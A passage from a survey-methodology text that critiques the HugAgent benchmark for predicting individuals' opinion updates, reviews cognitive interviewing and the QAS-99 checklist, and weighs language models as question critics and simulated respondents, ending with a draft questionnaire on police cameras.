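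The researcher should run the follow-ups on a model in two ways, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one. In the same conversation, the model's input includes the reason it named, so it may lower its rating only to be consistent with that reason. Dana's situation is comparable, since she also remembers what she said. In a fresh conversation, the researcher can state the change as a fact in the original item, and the model has no earlier reason to match. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's output varies too much for a single run to settle whether an explanation is faithful, so each version needs many runs. If the model is predicting Dana's answers, the researcher should compare its change in rating with her own fall from 6 to 4. HugAgent includes a related test of how people's views change.

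A respondent can fail the test even if the stated reason was true. Under the averaging rule, suppose a person's judgment is *J*, the total weight of her considerations is *W*, and the reason she names has favourability *s* and weight *w*. Removing that reason changes her judgment by

Δ*J* = *w*(*J* − *s*) / (*W* − *w*)

For Dana, this is 3 × (1 − 4)/(6 − 3), or −3, the same fall as in the blurred recordings example. But if all of somebody's considerations were equally favourable, *s* would equal *J* and removing one would change nothing, however important it was. A rating at the end of the scale may also stay there after a real change of opinion.

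Passing the follow-up doesn't prove that the reason produced the original rating. The follow-up draws attention to crime, so crime could affect the new answer even if it didn't affect the first. Dana might also lower her rating to be consistent, since she has just called solving crimes decisive. Model A's fresh conversations avoid that pressure, but they show only that its rating depends on whether the prompt describes the recordings as useful. The original 7.2 could still depend partly on something the follow-ups didn't change, such as the order of the answer options.

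## HugAgent: a questionnaire built on the four stages

In the follow-ups to the camera item, people suppose that a fact has changed and rate the cameras again. The HugAgent benchmark uses the same method on a larger scale to test predictions about individuals. Researchers based mainly at MIT built it and published it at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing. The benchmark covers universal healthcare, public surveillance cameras and upzoning (allowing larger apartment buildings in areas of low-density housing).

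Many of the same researchers had set out the underlying idea a year earlier in *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a simulated person can give plausible answers without coherent beliefs behind them. They say that most models, when asked what would change if the community ran the cameras, for example, rephrase their earlier position instead of revising it. They propose turning an interview into a diagram of what the person thinks causes what, and then testing whether a model's opinions change as the diagram implies. They don't expect perfect consistency, because people contradict themselves too, but they assume that people's justifications, unlike those of language models, rest on beliefs that a researcher can trace. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people fluently justified answers they hadn't given, are a reason to doubt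 that this is always true.

HugAgent has two tasks. In the inference task, a language model reads part of an interview and must infer what the person believes about one cause and its effect, such as whether more reliable technology would increase or reduce support for surveillance cameras. In the update task, the model must predict the person's answers after a hypothetical change, such as a two-day limit on keeping recordings. These answers are the person's new support for the policy, from 1 to 10, and how much several reasons now matter to them, from 1 to 5.

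### The three questionnaires

HugAgent bases its healthcare questionnaire on the four stages in Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski's 2000 book. For comprehension, the questionnaire defines terms such as universal healthcare. For retrieval, it asks people to recall relevant experiences, such as delays in getting care or dealings with public services. For judgment, it asks them to weigh trade-offs and reflect on their values. For response, it gives them numerical scales.

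People rate their support for universal healthcare from 1 to 10. They also rate from 1 to 5 how much each of 13 reasons, such as fairness, efficiency and innovation, influences their view. The researchers tried to word these reasons neutrally and to include some that could count for or against the policy. Four scenarios follow:

- Universal healthcare lowers the country's costs but lengthens waiting times.
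- The respondent's household saves $3,000 a year.
- Private insurance continues alongside the public system.
- The public system covers only essential services.

After each scenario, people rate their support again, along with the reasons most relevant to it, such as "I worry about tax increases".

The surveillance questionnaire also follows the four stages. It has 12 reasons and three scenarios. In one scenario, crime falls but there is a risk of false arrests. In another, recordings can be stored for only 48 hours, and in the third, the community controls the cameras. People rate three to five of the reasons again after each scenario. The zoning questionnaire has a similar structure, with scenarios such as a 10–15% fall in rents, but the four-stage model doesn't appear in its description.

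The scenarios are the most useful part of this design. A model told only that Dana supports cameras could guess a rating of 7. But it needs some information about her reasons to predict how far her support would fall if the police deleted recordings after two days.

### The interview chatbot

All participants complete a questionnaire, and some then talk to a chatbot called Trace-Your-Thinking. They can type or speak, and revise any answer before submitting the transcript. HugAgent describes this as thinking aloud, but a revised transcript is closer to a considered statement than to a record of what came to mind.

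The chatbot runs on GPT-4 or a Qwen model and builds a causal belief network for each person. This is a diagram whose points are concepts and whose arrows show which concepts the person thinks affect others. The network starts with only the person's stance on the policy. The software picks out further concepts from the person's answers and promotes those mentioned often or confidently to "anchors".

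Until it has three anchors, the chatbot asks open questions such as "Tell me more about public safety." It then looks for gaps in the network. For example, if privacy is an anchor with no link to the person's stance, the chatbot asks how privacy affects their support. It can also ask what influences an anchor or how strong a link is. Near the end, it may ask whether the conversation has missed anything important.

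Each arrow has a value between −1 and +1 for the direction and strength of the effect. It also has a probability, which the software calculates as

*P* = σ(*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃)

Here *s*₁ measures how explicitly the person described a cause, *s*₂ is the language model's confidence in the link, and *s*₃ measures how closely the link resembles familiar patterns of reasoning. The *w*s are weights, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The formula measures how clearly the text suggests a link, although *HugAgent* writes *P* as the probability of one concept given another. If Dana said that cameras obviously cause less crime, her emphatic wording could produce a high *P* even if she thought the effect was small.

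The surveillance questionnaire's stated purpose was to test whether a language model combined with such a network simulates people better than one with only a persona. The network guided the interviews, but the published results include no system that combines a model with a network, so they don't show whether the network would improve predictions.

### The participants and the retest

The researchers recruited more than 120 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and kept 54. They excluded people whose answers were repetitive or very short, who mostly challenged the task, or whose interviews produced fewer than five concepts. This probably removed many careless respondents, but may also have removed people with little to say. Both the civil liberties campaigner who retrieves a ready-made verdict and someone with no real opinion might fail these checks. HugAgent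 therefore can't show how well models predict such people.

The final data contain 356 inference items and 1,386 update items. For the update items, the correct answer is the rating the person gave. For the inference items, a language model wrote both the questions and the answer key. It searched each conversation for remarks about cause and effect, turned them into questions, and decided which answer each remark supported. If it misread a remark, the answer key could be wrong, and a tested model could lose a point for a correct answer.

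To find out how consistent people are, the researchers contacted participants again after 14 days. Eighteen completed the retest, and the researchers kept the 13 whose demographic answers passed a consistency check. These people matched their earlier answers on 84.84% of inference items and 85.66% of update items. A rating on an update item counted as a match if it was close to the earlier one. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers kept only 10 people and reported 83.10% for inference items and 88.22% for update items.

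The researchers treat these figures as the human ceiling for models, but a model could do better than the retest. Suppose each of Dana's answers is her usual opinion plus some random error. Her two answers differ because both contain errors, while a perfect forecast of her usual opinion would miss only by the error in the answer being predicted, so it could beat her own retest. On the other hand, people who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are, and the 13 people who passed the check were probably more careful than average.

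### How well models predicted people

The table shows results for selected models. A prediction in the update task counts as correct if it is within one point on a 5-point scale or two points on a 10-point scale. The average error is in points, after conversion to a 5-point scale.

| Source of the answers | Inference, correct | Update, correct | Update, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people after 14 days | 84.84% | 85.66% | 0.68 |
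| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.04% | 68.61% | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.39% | 67.57% | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 73.36% | 67.13% | 1.17 |
| GPT-4o | 74.66% | 63.11% | 1.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.18% | 58.82% | 1.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 75.30% | 58.21% | 1.43 |
| Most common answer every time | 65.77% | 58.18% | 2.54 |
| Random guess | 51.89% | 43.12% | 1.88 |

The gap between people and models is clear for updates. When the researchers allowed for the small number of participants, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 64.4% to 72.7%, well below the human interval of 80.9% to 90.4%. For inference, the intervals overlap, so the researchers don't claim a definite gap.

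Always guessing the most common answer is correct for 58.18% of updates, and six of the tested systems score between 58.2% and 59.0%. Lenient scoring is part of the reason. On a 5-point scale, for example, a constant guess of 3 counts as correct for anyone who answers 2, 3 or 4. When the researchers accepted only exact matches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 27.36%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 35.65%.

The models have much lower average errors than the constant guess, but the constant guess's reported error of 2.54 is hard to reconcile with its accuracy. If it is within one point 58% of the time on a 5-point scale and otherwise misses by at most four, its average error can't exceed 2.25. The 2.54 may therefore have been calculated on a different scale.

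The Qwen results are also odd. Four Qwen models score within half a point of one another on both tasks. On healthcare updates, the 7B and 32B models have the same accuracy and the same variation between runs, to two decimal places, despite their difference in size. This could be a coincidence, but it is worth checking before using the benchmark.

All the models tested date from 2024 and 2025. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, came out in autumn 2025. Nobody seems to have published results for models from 2026, so the scores don't show how well current models would do. Newer models didn't always score higher. GPT-4o, from 2024, beat the later GPT-5 mini on updates by nearly five percentage points.

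### Detecting a change and predicting its direction

The researchers also split the update task into two questions, asking whether a person's rating changes and whether it rises or falls. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether the rating changed in 49.36% of cases and about the direction in 88.89%. People in the retest scored 80.00% and 96.67%. The researchers conclude that models are "change-averse", meaning they tend to leave opinions unchanged.

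That may be true, but the score for detecting change also falls when a model predicts a change that didn't happen. The direction score covers only cases in which both the person's rating and the predicted rating changed, so it leaves out every change the model missed. It also seems to rest on very few cases, since GPT-4o's percentages are consistent with a set of 47 healthcare items, of which only 9 or 18 counted towards the direction score. The human figure of 80.00% is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from 61.53% to 98.47%.

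HugAgent combines the two scores into one measure:

directional accuracy = 0.3 × (change detected) + 0.7 × (direction correct)

This formula can give a high score to a model that is usually wrong about whether opinions changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right about whether healthcare opinions changed in only 38.30% of cases, but it got the direction right in every case scored for direction. Its directional accuracy was therefore 81.49%, the highest of any model for healthcare. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can predict Dana's reaction to a new fact should look at the two parts of the score separately.

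### What the models used from the interviews

A model might do well by knowing what people of a certain age and income usually think, without using anything specific to the individual. To test this, the researchers changed what the models received about each person:

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o, inference | GPT-4o, update | Qwen2.5 32B, inference | Qwen2.5 32B, update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
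| Demographics only | 58.49% | 39.83% | 50.92% | 32.12% |
| The person's own answers on the same topic | 74.66% | 63.11% | 77.17% | 58.96% |
| The person's own answers on another topic | 58.56% | 44.64% | 55.76% | 33.13% |
| Another person's answers on the same topic | 54.45% | 39.30% | 60.44% | 38.16% |

The person's own answers on the same topic helped a great deal, while answers from someone else or on another topic helped much less or not at all. The researchers infer that models match a question to related remarks in the interview rather than forming a general picture of how the person reasons.

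The comparison between people shows that the models used information about the individual, but they may not have used her reasoning, because the full prompts included survey answers as well as the interview. If Dana rated cameras 7 before a scenario, a model could predict 7 afterwards and often be close enough without knowing why she chose it. The published baselines don't include repeating each person's earlier rating, which would be harder for the models to beat than a random guess.

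The comparison between topics is also hard to interpret, because nobody tested how well a person could predict someone's views on one topic from their views on another. Someone who knew only Dana's views on healthcare might struggle to predict her views on apartment buildings. The researchers argue that people have stable values that apply across topics, and describe one participant who put safety first, opposed redistribution and distrusted the government except on policing. They also report that, for each of four people, GPT-4o did best with answers on the same topic, next best with answers on another topic, and worst with demographics alone. But their table shows ties for three of the four people on at least one task, and four people are too few to show how closely opinions on different policies are usually connected.

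Longer interviews didn't reliably help with updates. GPT-4o was correct for 64.19% of updates with five interview answers and 63.11% with the full interview, although its inference score rose from 71.68% to 74.66%. In another test, with 23 people and the surveillance scenarios, the researchers kept the first seven answers and replaced the rest with unrelated answers about the weather. Qwen-plus did as well as before, or slightly better. Its performance dropped sharply when they removed the first seven answers. This may be because people give their main reasons early, but the chatbot's later questions may also be worse.

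### Faults in the questions

The surveillance questionnaire follows the four stages, but its description doesn't mention a definition of public surveillance. If the item has none, it shares the main fault of the draft Dana first heard. The zoning questionnaire has a different comprehension problem. In one scenario, the respondent's monthly rent has fallen, which doesn't apply to homeowners such as the participant whose interview appears in the paper as an example.

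The same scenario asks how the fall in rent would affect people's stance, but the scale runs from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". Someone whose support rises from 2 to 3 could answer 3, her new level, or 6, to indicate a small increase. The sample surveillance item has the same problem, since it has people rate from 1 to 10 how a limit on storing recordings would affect their opinion.

For retrieval, the surveillance questionnaire sensibly asks about experiences after the first support rating, so these questions can't influence that rating. But people answer them and rate 12 reasons before they reach the scenarios. If Dana's support falls after the scenario about false arrests, the scenario may have lowered it, or the list of reasons may have reminded her of privacy. The questionnaire needs a scenario with an irrelevant change, like the repainted camera poles, to separate these effects.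 Some scenarios also change two things at once, such as national costs and waiting times, so a new rating doesn't show which change mattered.

The ratings of reasons are meant to show how people reach a judgment, but they often don't show whether a reason made someone more or less supportive. In the zoning questionnaire, people rate the size of each factor's influence "regardless of whether the impact was positive or negative". In the surveillance example, the person rates privacy 4 after learning that the police would keep recordings for only two days. She might still be worried about privacy, or she might support the cameras because the limit protects it. This ambiguity could help explain why every system predicted support ratings more accurately than reason ratings. GPT-4o, for instance, was correct for 70.47% of support ratings and 62.22% of reason ratings.

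At the response stage, the printed zoning questionnaire pairs a question with the wrong scale. It asks how much each reason influences the person's opinion, but the scale runs from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly support"). Someone who opposes new buildings mainly because of traffic could rate traffic 10 to show that it influences them strongly, or 1 to show that they strongly oppose the buildings. This may be only a printing error, since the paper elsewhere describes a scale from 1 (no impact) to 5 (very large impact).

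The chatbot's questions have more serious faults. Many ask for three things at once. In the example interview, one question asks how confident the participant is that denser housing affects support for upzoning, whether the effect is positive or negative, and how strong it is. The participant replies that the effect will be negative and talks about the kind of people who might move in, but doesn't say how confident he is. (The paper describes him as simulated or anonymised, so he may not be real.) Combined questions also caused trouble in the AI interviews on immigration and tariffs.

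The software can also mistake a phrase for a concept. It treated "Negative Effect" as something that might influence opinions, and asked a question that a human interviewer probably never would have: whether small changes in "Negative Effect" would noticeably change support for upzoning. The respondent was puzzled: "it's called 'Negative Effect' because it affects people in a bad way".

These questions often don't make clear whose support they concern. The chatbot seems to be building a diagram of the respondent's own beliefs, but it asks about "Support for Upzoning", and he sometimes describes what other people would think. Asked about low-income people, for example, he says they would of course support cheaper housing but existing residents like him wouldn't. An answer key that records this as a positive or negative effect could misstate his own reasons even if it accurately reflects his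 view of public opinion.

### Whether the four stages helped

The researchers acknowledge several limits. The sample is small, especially for the retest, and the three policies may not represent other kinds of reasoning. People may simplify, rationalise or revise their explanations as they give them, so self-reports don't give direct access to their thinking. Numerical ratings can hide mixed motives. The results also depend on the chatbot's follow-up questions, the wording of the prompts, the model versions and the amount of context.

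HugAgent also doesn't test the four-stage model. It includes no experiment that removes the definitions, moves the questions about experience or changes the answer scales while keeping everything else the same. A model's score therefore doesn't show at which stage its prediction went wrong or whether the stages improved the questionnaire.

The description of the zoning questionnaire doesn't mention the stages, so comparing zoning with the other two topics is the closest we can get to testing whether the stages helped. In the retest, people were about equally consistent on updates for zoning (85.86%), healthcare (85.75%) and surveillance (85.33%). Of the 15 systems the researchers compared in detail, 11 predicted updates most accurately for zoning. These figures give no sign that basing a questionnaire on the stages made people's answers steadier or easier to predict. But the topics differ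 in many other ways, and the zoning questionnaire shares much of its design with the other two, so the figures aren't good evidence against the stages either.

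## Testing draft questions on people and on models

If HugAgent's researchers had watched a few people answer the rent scenario, they might have seen someone hesitate over whether to give her new level of support or the size of the change. Survey researchers call this kind of trial a pretest. Pretesting is the main practical use of the four-stage model, because researchers can use the stages to decide where to look for faults before hundreds of people have answered a bad question.

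### Cognitive interviews

In a cognitive interview, someone answers a draft question and then describes how she arrived at her answer. *Cognitive Interviewing*, a University of Michigan guide, describes the usual form as an in-depth interview with each member of a small, deliberately chosen sample. People may think aloud while they answer, or the interviewer may use probes. According to Hadler (2025), typical probes ask how people understood a term or why they chose an answer option. Researchers also put probes in web surveys, which reach more people but have no interviewer to follow up an unclear reply.

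Quality-of-life research has a similar model with its own probes, by Rapkin and Schwartz. *A 'short walk' is longer before radiotherapy than afterwards* compares it with Tourangeau's. Rapkin and Schwartz divide judgment into choosing a standard of comparison and combining what comes to mind. The standard matters because, if patients' idea of a short walk shrinks during treatment, they could report no change even though they are walking less.

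The judgment probe in this table asks about the standard of comparison:

| Stage | Probe for the camera item | A reply that would reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "In your own words, what is this question asking?" | Dana includes cameras in shops |
| Retrieval | "What came to mind, and how did you come to think of it?" | She thought only of a story in that morning's news |
| Judgment | "Were you comparing these cameras with anything?" | She compared them with having no police at all |
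| Response | "How did you choose between 'moderately support' and the options next to it?" | She sees no difference between "moderately" and "strongly" |

Small samples can miss problems. If one person in ten misreads an item and the researcher interviews ten people chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them misreads it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If one person in twenty misreads it, the chance is 40%. Ten interviews also can't show how common a problem is.

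Probes can also create the problems they are used to find. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*, during the pretest of an American questionnaire on Latino health. They randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of probe and analysed 67 of the interviews. One question asked how important it is that people are judged by their own actions and not their relatives'. Interviewers then asked one group whether they had thought mainly of judgments by strangers, a reading the researchers considered unlikely. They asked the other group who they had pictured doing the judging.

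People accepted the unlikely reading as their only one in 38.6% of cases when the interviewer suggested it, but volunteered it in only 9.6% when the probe was open. The gap is smaller, 45% against 23%, when people who also mentioned another reading are included. Interviewers could read out a list of possible readings when someone was stuck, which may account for part of the 23%. Suggested readings had the most influence on people without a bachelor's degree, who accepted them 53% of the time, compared with 31% for people with a degree.

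An interviewer testing the camera item should therefore ask "What can these cameras do?" and not "Did you think the cameras could recognise faces?"

### A checklist for draft questions

A researcher can look for faults in draft questions before interviewing anyone. *Question Appraisal System QAS-99* (Willis and Lessler, 1999), developed at the Research Triangle Institute, is a checklist of 27 yes/no decisions in eight steps: reading, instructions, clarity, assumptions, knowledge and memory, sensitivity and bias, response categories, and other problems.

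The order of the steps loosely follows the process of answering a question, and the checklist is partly based on an earlier method for classifying the mental processes involved. But Willis and Lessler removed the codes for memory and judgment processes and concentrated on visible features of the question. The checklist therefore covers comprehension and response in much more detail than retrieval and judgment. None of the codes in the first seven steps covers the influence of earlier questions, so applying them would not have revealed the problem with asking Dana about crime first.

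The camera questionnaire still needs its item on facial recognition. Here is a poor first draft:

> Do you agree that the city should install more cameras and use facial recognition to keep residents safe?
>
> Strongly agree / Agree / Disagree / Strongly disagree

It has at least six problems on the checklist:

| Code | Problem in the draft |
|---|---|
| 3b, technical term | It doesn't explain facial recognition |
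| 3c, vague | It doesn't say which cameras, or how many more |
| 4c, double-barrelled | Someone may want more cameras but no facial recognition |
| 5b, attitude may not exist | People who have never thought about the issue can't say so |
| 6c, socially acceptable response implied | "Do you agree" and "keep residents safe" both favour a yes |
| 7e, overlapping categories | Anyone who strongly agrees also agrees |

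A better version keeps the wording of the first camera item and changes only the second sentence:

> The police in a city of half a million people run video cameras that record its main streets and squares day and night. Software compares the faces on camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. Do you support or oppose the police running these cameras?

This version, with the same ten labelled options, "don't know" and "prefer not to answer", avoids all six problems. It is long for a telephone interview, which the checklist also counts as a fault. Willis and Lessler tell users to be strict and expect few questions to go unflagged, so a flagged question needs another look but not always a rewrite.

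### Language models as critics of questions

*Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the British research programme Survey Futures, tested whether language models can apply the checklist. GPT-4 appraised 118 draft questions written by students on a questionnaire design course. The students had already appraised their own questions, and an expert with more than 20 years' experience also appraised them.

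GPT-4 agreed with the expert on 63% of the decisions, almost as often as the students did (64%). Much of this agreement came from decisions where neither side saw a problem, so the flags themselves are more informative:

| Appraiser | Problems flagged per question | Share of the expert's flags also found | Share of own flags the expert didn't confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 | 22% | 25% |
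| Students | 6.3 | 37% | 31% |
| Expert | 12.1 | – | – |

GPT-4 was particularly likely to miss double-barrelled questions, missing answer options and wording that makes one answer sound more respectable, so it might have missed some of the worst faults in the facial recognition draft.

The expert's flags are an imperfect standard. On a subset of 30 questions, three experts agreed with one another on only 72% of decisions, while the language models' decisions matched the experts' on 69%. Roberts and colleagues also note that the expert may have flagged too much.

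Claude Sonnet 4.6 appraised the same 30 questions and found 62% of the expert's flags for problems that can bias answers, such as demanding recall and sensitive wording. GPT-4 found 21%, though more of Claude's flags were unconfirmed. (A note under one table names GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead, so it is worth confirming which models the researchers used.) GPT-4 is now very old, so its results are a poor guide to what current models would miss.

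*LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026), another Survey Futures working paper, tested whether models could find problems planted in 20 questions, with seven questions from the European Social Survey as controls. It compared three prompts for simulated cognitive testing with a simpler prompt for expert review. The best combination of prompt and model found 75% of the planted problems with few false positives. The two approaches found different kinds of problem, so a researcher could use both.

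The two papers' figures of 75% and 22% don't conflict. Planted faults are probably easier to spot than everything a strict expert might object to, and the papers used different models and prompts. The evidence on false positives is thin, because with only seven controls, a single false alarm would make the rate 14%.

Results depended heavily on the prompt and the model. Structured prompts that worked well on open-weight models did poorly on the one proprietary model in the test. The open-weight models found more of the faults but were much worse at telling faulty questions from good ones. Roberts and colleagues improved GPT-4's performance on some codes by rewording the checklist's steps and prompting it to appraise questions more critically. A researcher should try any prompt on a few questions with known faults, and a few without, before relying on it.

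The expert needed about 15 minutes per question, and the language model needed less than one. In *LLMs for survey pretesting*, a full evaluation of 20 questions took under an hour and cost a few dollars. Since a model is so quick and inexpensive, it makes sense to run one first and use interviews for what it can't settle. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, recommends keeping people involved in every step that uses AI.

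### Predicting answers is a different task

A language model can also play the respondents in a pretest. For *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) registered their predictions in July 2026, before anybody had answered the questions, which came from an annual survey of Baltimore City and the surrounding county. For each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, GPT-4.1 received a demographic profile and the person's answers to 258 questions. It then answered 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey, which 1,161 people completed.

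The table shows how well the simulation put the 22 questions in the right order, for example from the lowest average answer to the highest. A score of 1 means the order matches perfectly, and 0 means there is no relation. The last column compares two random halves of the real respondents, which gives a rough upper limit on the simulation's score.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and people | Two halves of the people |
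|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation passed the thresholds set in advance for four of the six rankings, but failed on the spread of answers and on political differences. GPT-4.1 could not have memorised the 2026 answers, but ten of the questions had also appeared in the 2024 survey. Without those ten, the match for average answers was slightly better, at 0.80.

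The simulation's failure on politics matters for an item on police cameras, but the study doesn't show how a simulation would do on an issue that divides conservatives and liberals. The two groups differed little on most of these questions, many of which were about everyday matters such as opening windows, so there was little to predict. The simulation also ranked questions about attitudes less well (0.63) than questions about behaviour and experience (0.85).

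Simulated answers bunched together far more than real ones. 85% of the simulated respondents said they walked "a few times a week", compared with 16% of the real ones. The simulation also overestimated how much people knew. It predicted that 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, but 56% of the real respondents knew nothing about it.

None of this tests whether a simulation can find a faulty question, and Bafna and colleagues say they did not examine problems with comprehension, retrieval or choosing a response. A model might correctly predict that 60% of people would agree with the double-barrelled draft above, but we still wouldn't know what they had agreed to. A critic can also spot the double question without knowing how people will answer it.

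Predictions are useful for choosing among questions that are already sound. If nearly every simulated respondent fully supports the cameras, the researcher might try the item on a few dozen people before adding it to the questionnaire. But she shouldn't drop the item because the simulated answers hardly vary, or leave out "don't know" because no simulated respondent chose it.

### Probing a model as a respondent

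If a model will answer the questionnaire alongside people, the researcher should pretest the items on that model too. The model's explanations may not reflect how it chose its answers, so it is better to use checks with a known right answer or to compare its ratings under different prompts.

For comprehension, the researcher can ask for a paraphrase in a separate conversation. If it repeatedly turns police cameras into "security cameras", the wording may be unclear, but a correct paraphrase is only weak evidence, as explained earlier. A harder test is to describe particular cameras and ask whether the first camera item covers them:

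> - A police camera on the main square
> - A shop's camera that also films the pavement
> - A police camera on a main street that recognises faces
> - A police camera on a main street that reads number plates

The first three answers should be yes, no and no. The item doesn't settle the fourth, so the model should be able to answer "unclear". People can take the same test at the end of a cognitive interview, and anyone who says yes to everything will get the second and third wrong. If many people assume that number-plate cameras are included and others assume they aren't, the researcher could change the item's second sentence to "The cameras do not recognise faces or read number plates."

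The researcher next checks whether the rating follows the definition by running the original item, a version in which the cameras do use facial recognition, and a version with a harmless change, such as "24 hours a day" for "day and night". Rupprecht and colleagues used the same basic method in more than 167,000 simulated interviews. Suppose 50 runs of each version give average ratings of 7.2, 5.0 and 7.1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of a difference between two averages is √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2, so chance could easily explain the gap of 0.1 but not the gap of 2.2. The model's rating therefore depends on what the item says about facial recognition.

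If the rating doesn't move, the model may have missed the change, given it no weight, or returned its usual number. The test with the four cameras helps rule out the first explanation. To check for the third, the researcher can make a drastic change, such as saying that the cameras also film inside people's homes. A model that still answers 7 is probably not responding to the description.

There is no correct size for the change in answers between versions of a question when the model gives its own answer. When it answers as a persona, the researcher can give the same versions to random groups of people and compare the change in their answers with the change in the model's.

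When the prompt describes a person, the researcher can check retrieval by asking about one fact that the description contains and one that it doesn't, such as whether a camera ever recorded a crime against that person. The model should answer the first question correctly and reply "unknown" to the second. The excess knowledge in the Baltimore simulation suggests that many models might fail. Passing shows that the fact is available to the model, but not that the fact affects the camera rating.

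To test the judgment stage, researchers can give the model one argument for the cameras and one against, then repeat the prompt with the order reversed. The rating should stay about the same when the order changes, and rise when the argument in favour becomes stronger, for instance when the cameras help to solve 30 robberies instead of 16. If the order affects the rating more than the strength of the argument does, the rating is a poor measure of how the model weighs the arguments.

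The last check is whether the model can tell neighbouring points on the scale apart. The researcher writes short opinions, asks a group of people to match each to one of the ten labels, and keeps those on which they mostly agree. "I'd keep the cameras, but I wouldn't mind much if they went" might be "slightly support", and "I'd be sorry to see the cameras go" might be "moderately support". The model then rates each opinion in a separate conversation. If it often gives neighbouring opinions the same number, or puts them in the wrong order, a one-point difference in its answers means little. If people can't agree on which opinions are "strongly" and which "very strongly", the scale has too many points for them as well. Passing this check shows that the model can match other people's opinions to the labels, but when it gives its own opinion, an answer of 7 could still be a habit.

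If one of these checks leads to new wording, people need to try the new version too. Mentioning number plates might help a model sort the cameras correctly, but it could also remind Dana of her petition.

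## Setting up the comparison and reading the results

Once the items have passed their pretests, the researcher can give the same questionnaire to people and language models. Before collecting answers, she has to choose the model's role, because each role suits a different research question.

| Role | Research question | What to compare the answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | What does this model say about cameras when it has no part to play? | The same model under other wordings, and other models |
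| Persona answers | Can the model reproduce how a group answers? | A sample of people from that group |
| Individual prediction | Can the model forecast Dana's answers from what she has said before? | Dana's own answers, and a guess based on other people's |

A researcher who only wants a group's overall results may not need personas. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had language models play up to 500 people, each described by four characteristics, and tick options in American and German surveys. The resulting percentages for each option were off by 12.4 percentage points on average. When Doudkin asked the same models directly what percentage of the population would tick each option, the average error was 6.3 points, and this method was more accurate in all nine comparisons.

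There were also many options that no persona ticked. With two of the five models tested, none of the simulated Americans had visited an emergency room, although 22% of the real respondents had. Asking each persona for the probability of ticking each option fixed this and cut the average error to 5.3 points, after an adjustment for a limit on the number of ticks in the German survey. But a good match isn't evidence that a model simulates individuals, because it can get fairly close to a population's totals without simulating anybody. For three narrower groups with no published figures, neither approach beat repeating the national percentages.

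Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated panels, but these results count against the usual way of validating them. The surveys were mostly about behaviour and experiences, so the errors could differ for ratings of a policy. This is easy to check by asking the model what percentage of people would choose each answer to the camera item.

### The full questionnaire

The assembled questionnaire includes the repairs from the earlier sections:

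> A. The police in a city of half a million people run video cameras that record its main streets and squares day and night. The cameras do not use facial recognition. Do you support or oppose the police running these cameras?
>
> 1 Completely oppose / 2 Very strongly oppose / 3 Strongly oppose / 4 Moderately oppose / 5 Slightly oppose / 6 Slightly support / 7 Moderately support / 8 Strongly support / 9 Very strongly support / 10 Completely support / Don't know / Prefer not to answer
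>
> B. The police in a city of half a million people run video cameras that record its main streets and squares day and night. Software compares the faces on camera with photographs of people the police are looking for. Do you support or oppose the police running these cameras? (Same options)
>
> C. What came to mind as you were answering the last question? Please include anything that pointed the other way.
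>
> *The remaining questions are about the cameras without facial recognition.*
>
> D. Should the police keep these cameras or take them down? If the police switched them off for good, would that be good or bad for the city? Would other cities be right or wrong to let their police run cameras like these? (Three separate items, each with ten labelled options)
>
> E. Does each of these make you more favourable to the cameras, less favourable, or make no difference? If it makes a difference, is it small, medium or large? The police can look back at the recordings after a crime. The cameras record everyone who passes. People can see that the cameras are there at night. The cameras cost money to run.
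>
> F. Which one of these mattered most to your answer about the cameras? The recordings help the police to solve crimes. The cameras make people feel safer at night. The cameras record everyone who passes. The cameras cost money to run. Something else. Nothing in particular.
>
> G. Suppose that [one change]. On the same scale from 1 to 10, would you then support or oppose the police running these cameras? (Asked three times, with different changes)
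>
> H. In one city, the police run cameras like these and solve 20 of every 100 street robberies. In another city, there are no such cameras and the police solve 15 of every 100. The cities are otherwise alike. Which arrangement do you prefer?
>
> I. In the past five years, has a video camera in a public place recorded a crime or accident that happened to you? (Yes / No / Don't know)

The items in D are new, so they need a pretest too. Together with A, they provide four measures of the same attitude. The researcher will need all four to test whether people and personas use the items in the same way.

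The changes in G depend on the answer to F:

| Reason | Change that removes it |
|---|---|
| The recordings help to solve crimes | They turn out not to help solve any crimes |
| The cameras make people feel safer | They make no difference to how safe people feel |
| The cameras record everyone | Software permanently blurs everyone not involved in a crime |
| The cameras cost money | They cost the city nothing to run |

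Each respondent gets the change that removes the reason she named, one that removes another reason, and the irrelevant change to the colour of the camera poles. Somebody who answers "something else" or "nothing in particular" gets two random changes from the table, plus the change of pole colour. The researcher should compare the ratings after the other changes with the rating for the repainted poles as well as the original rating.

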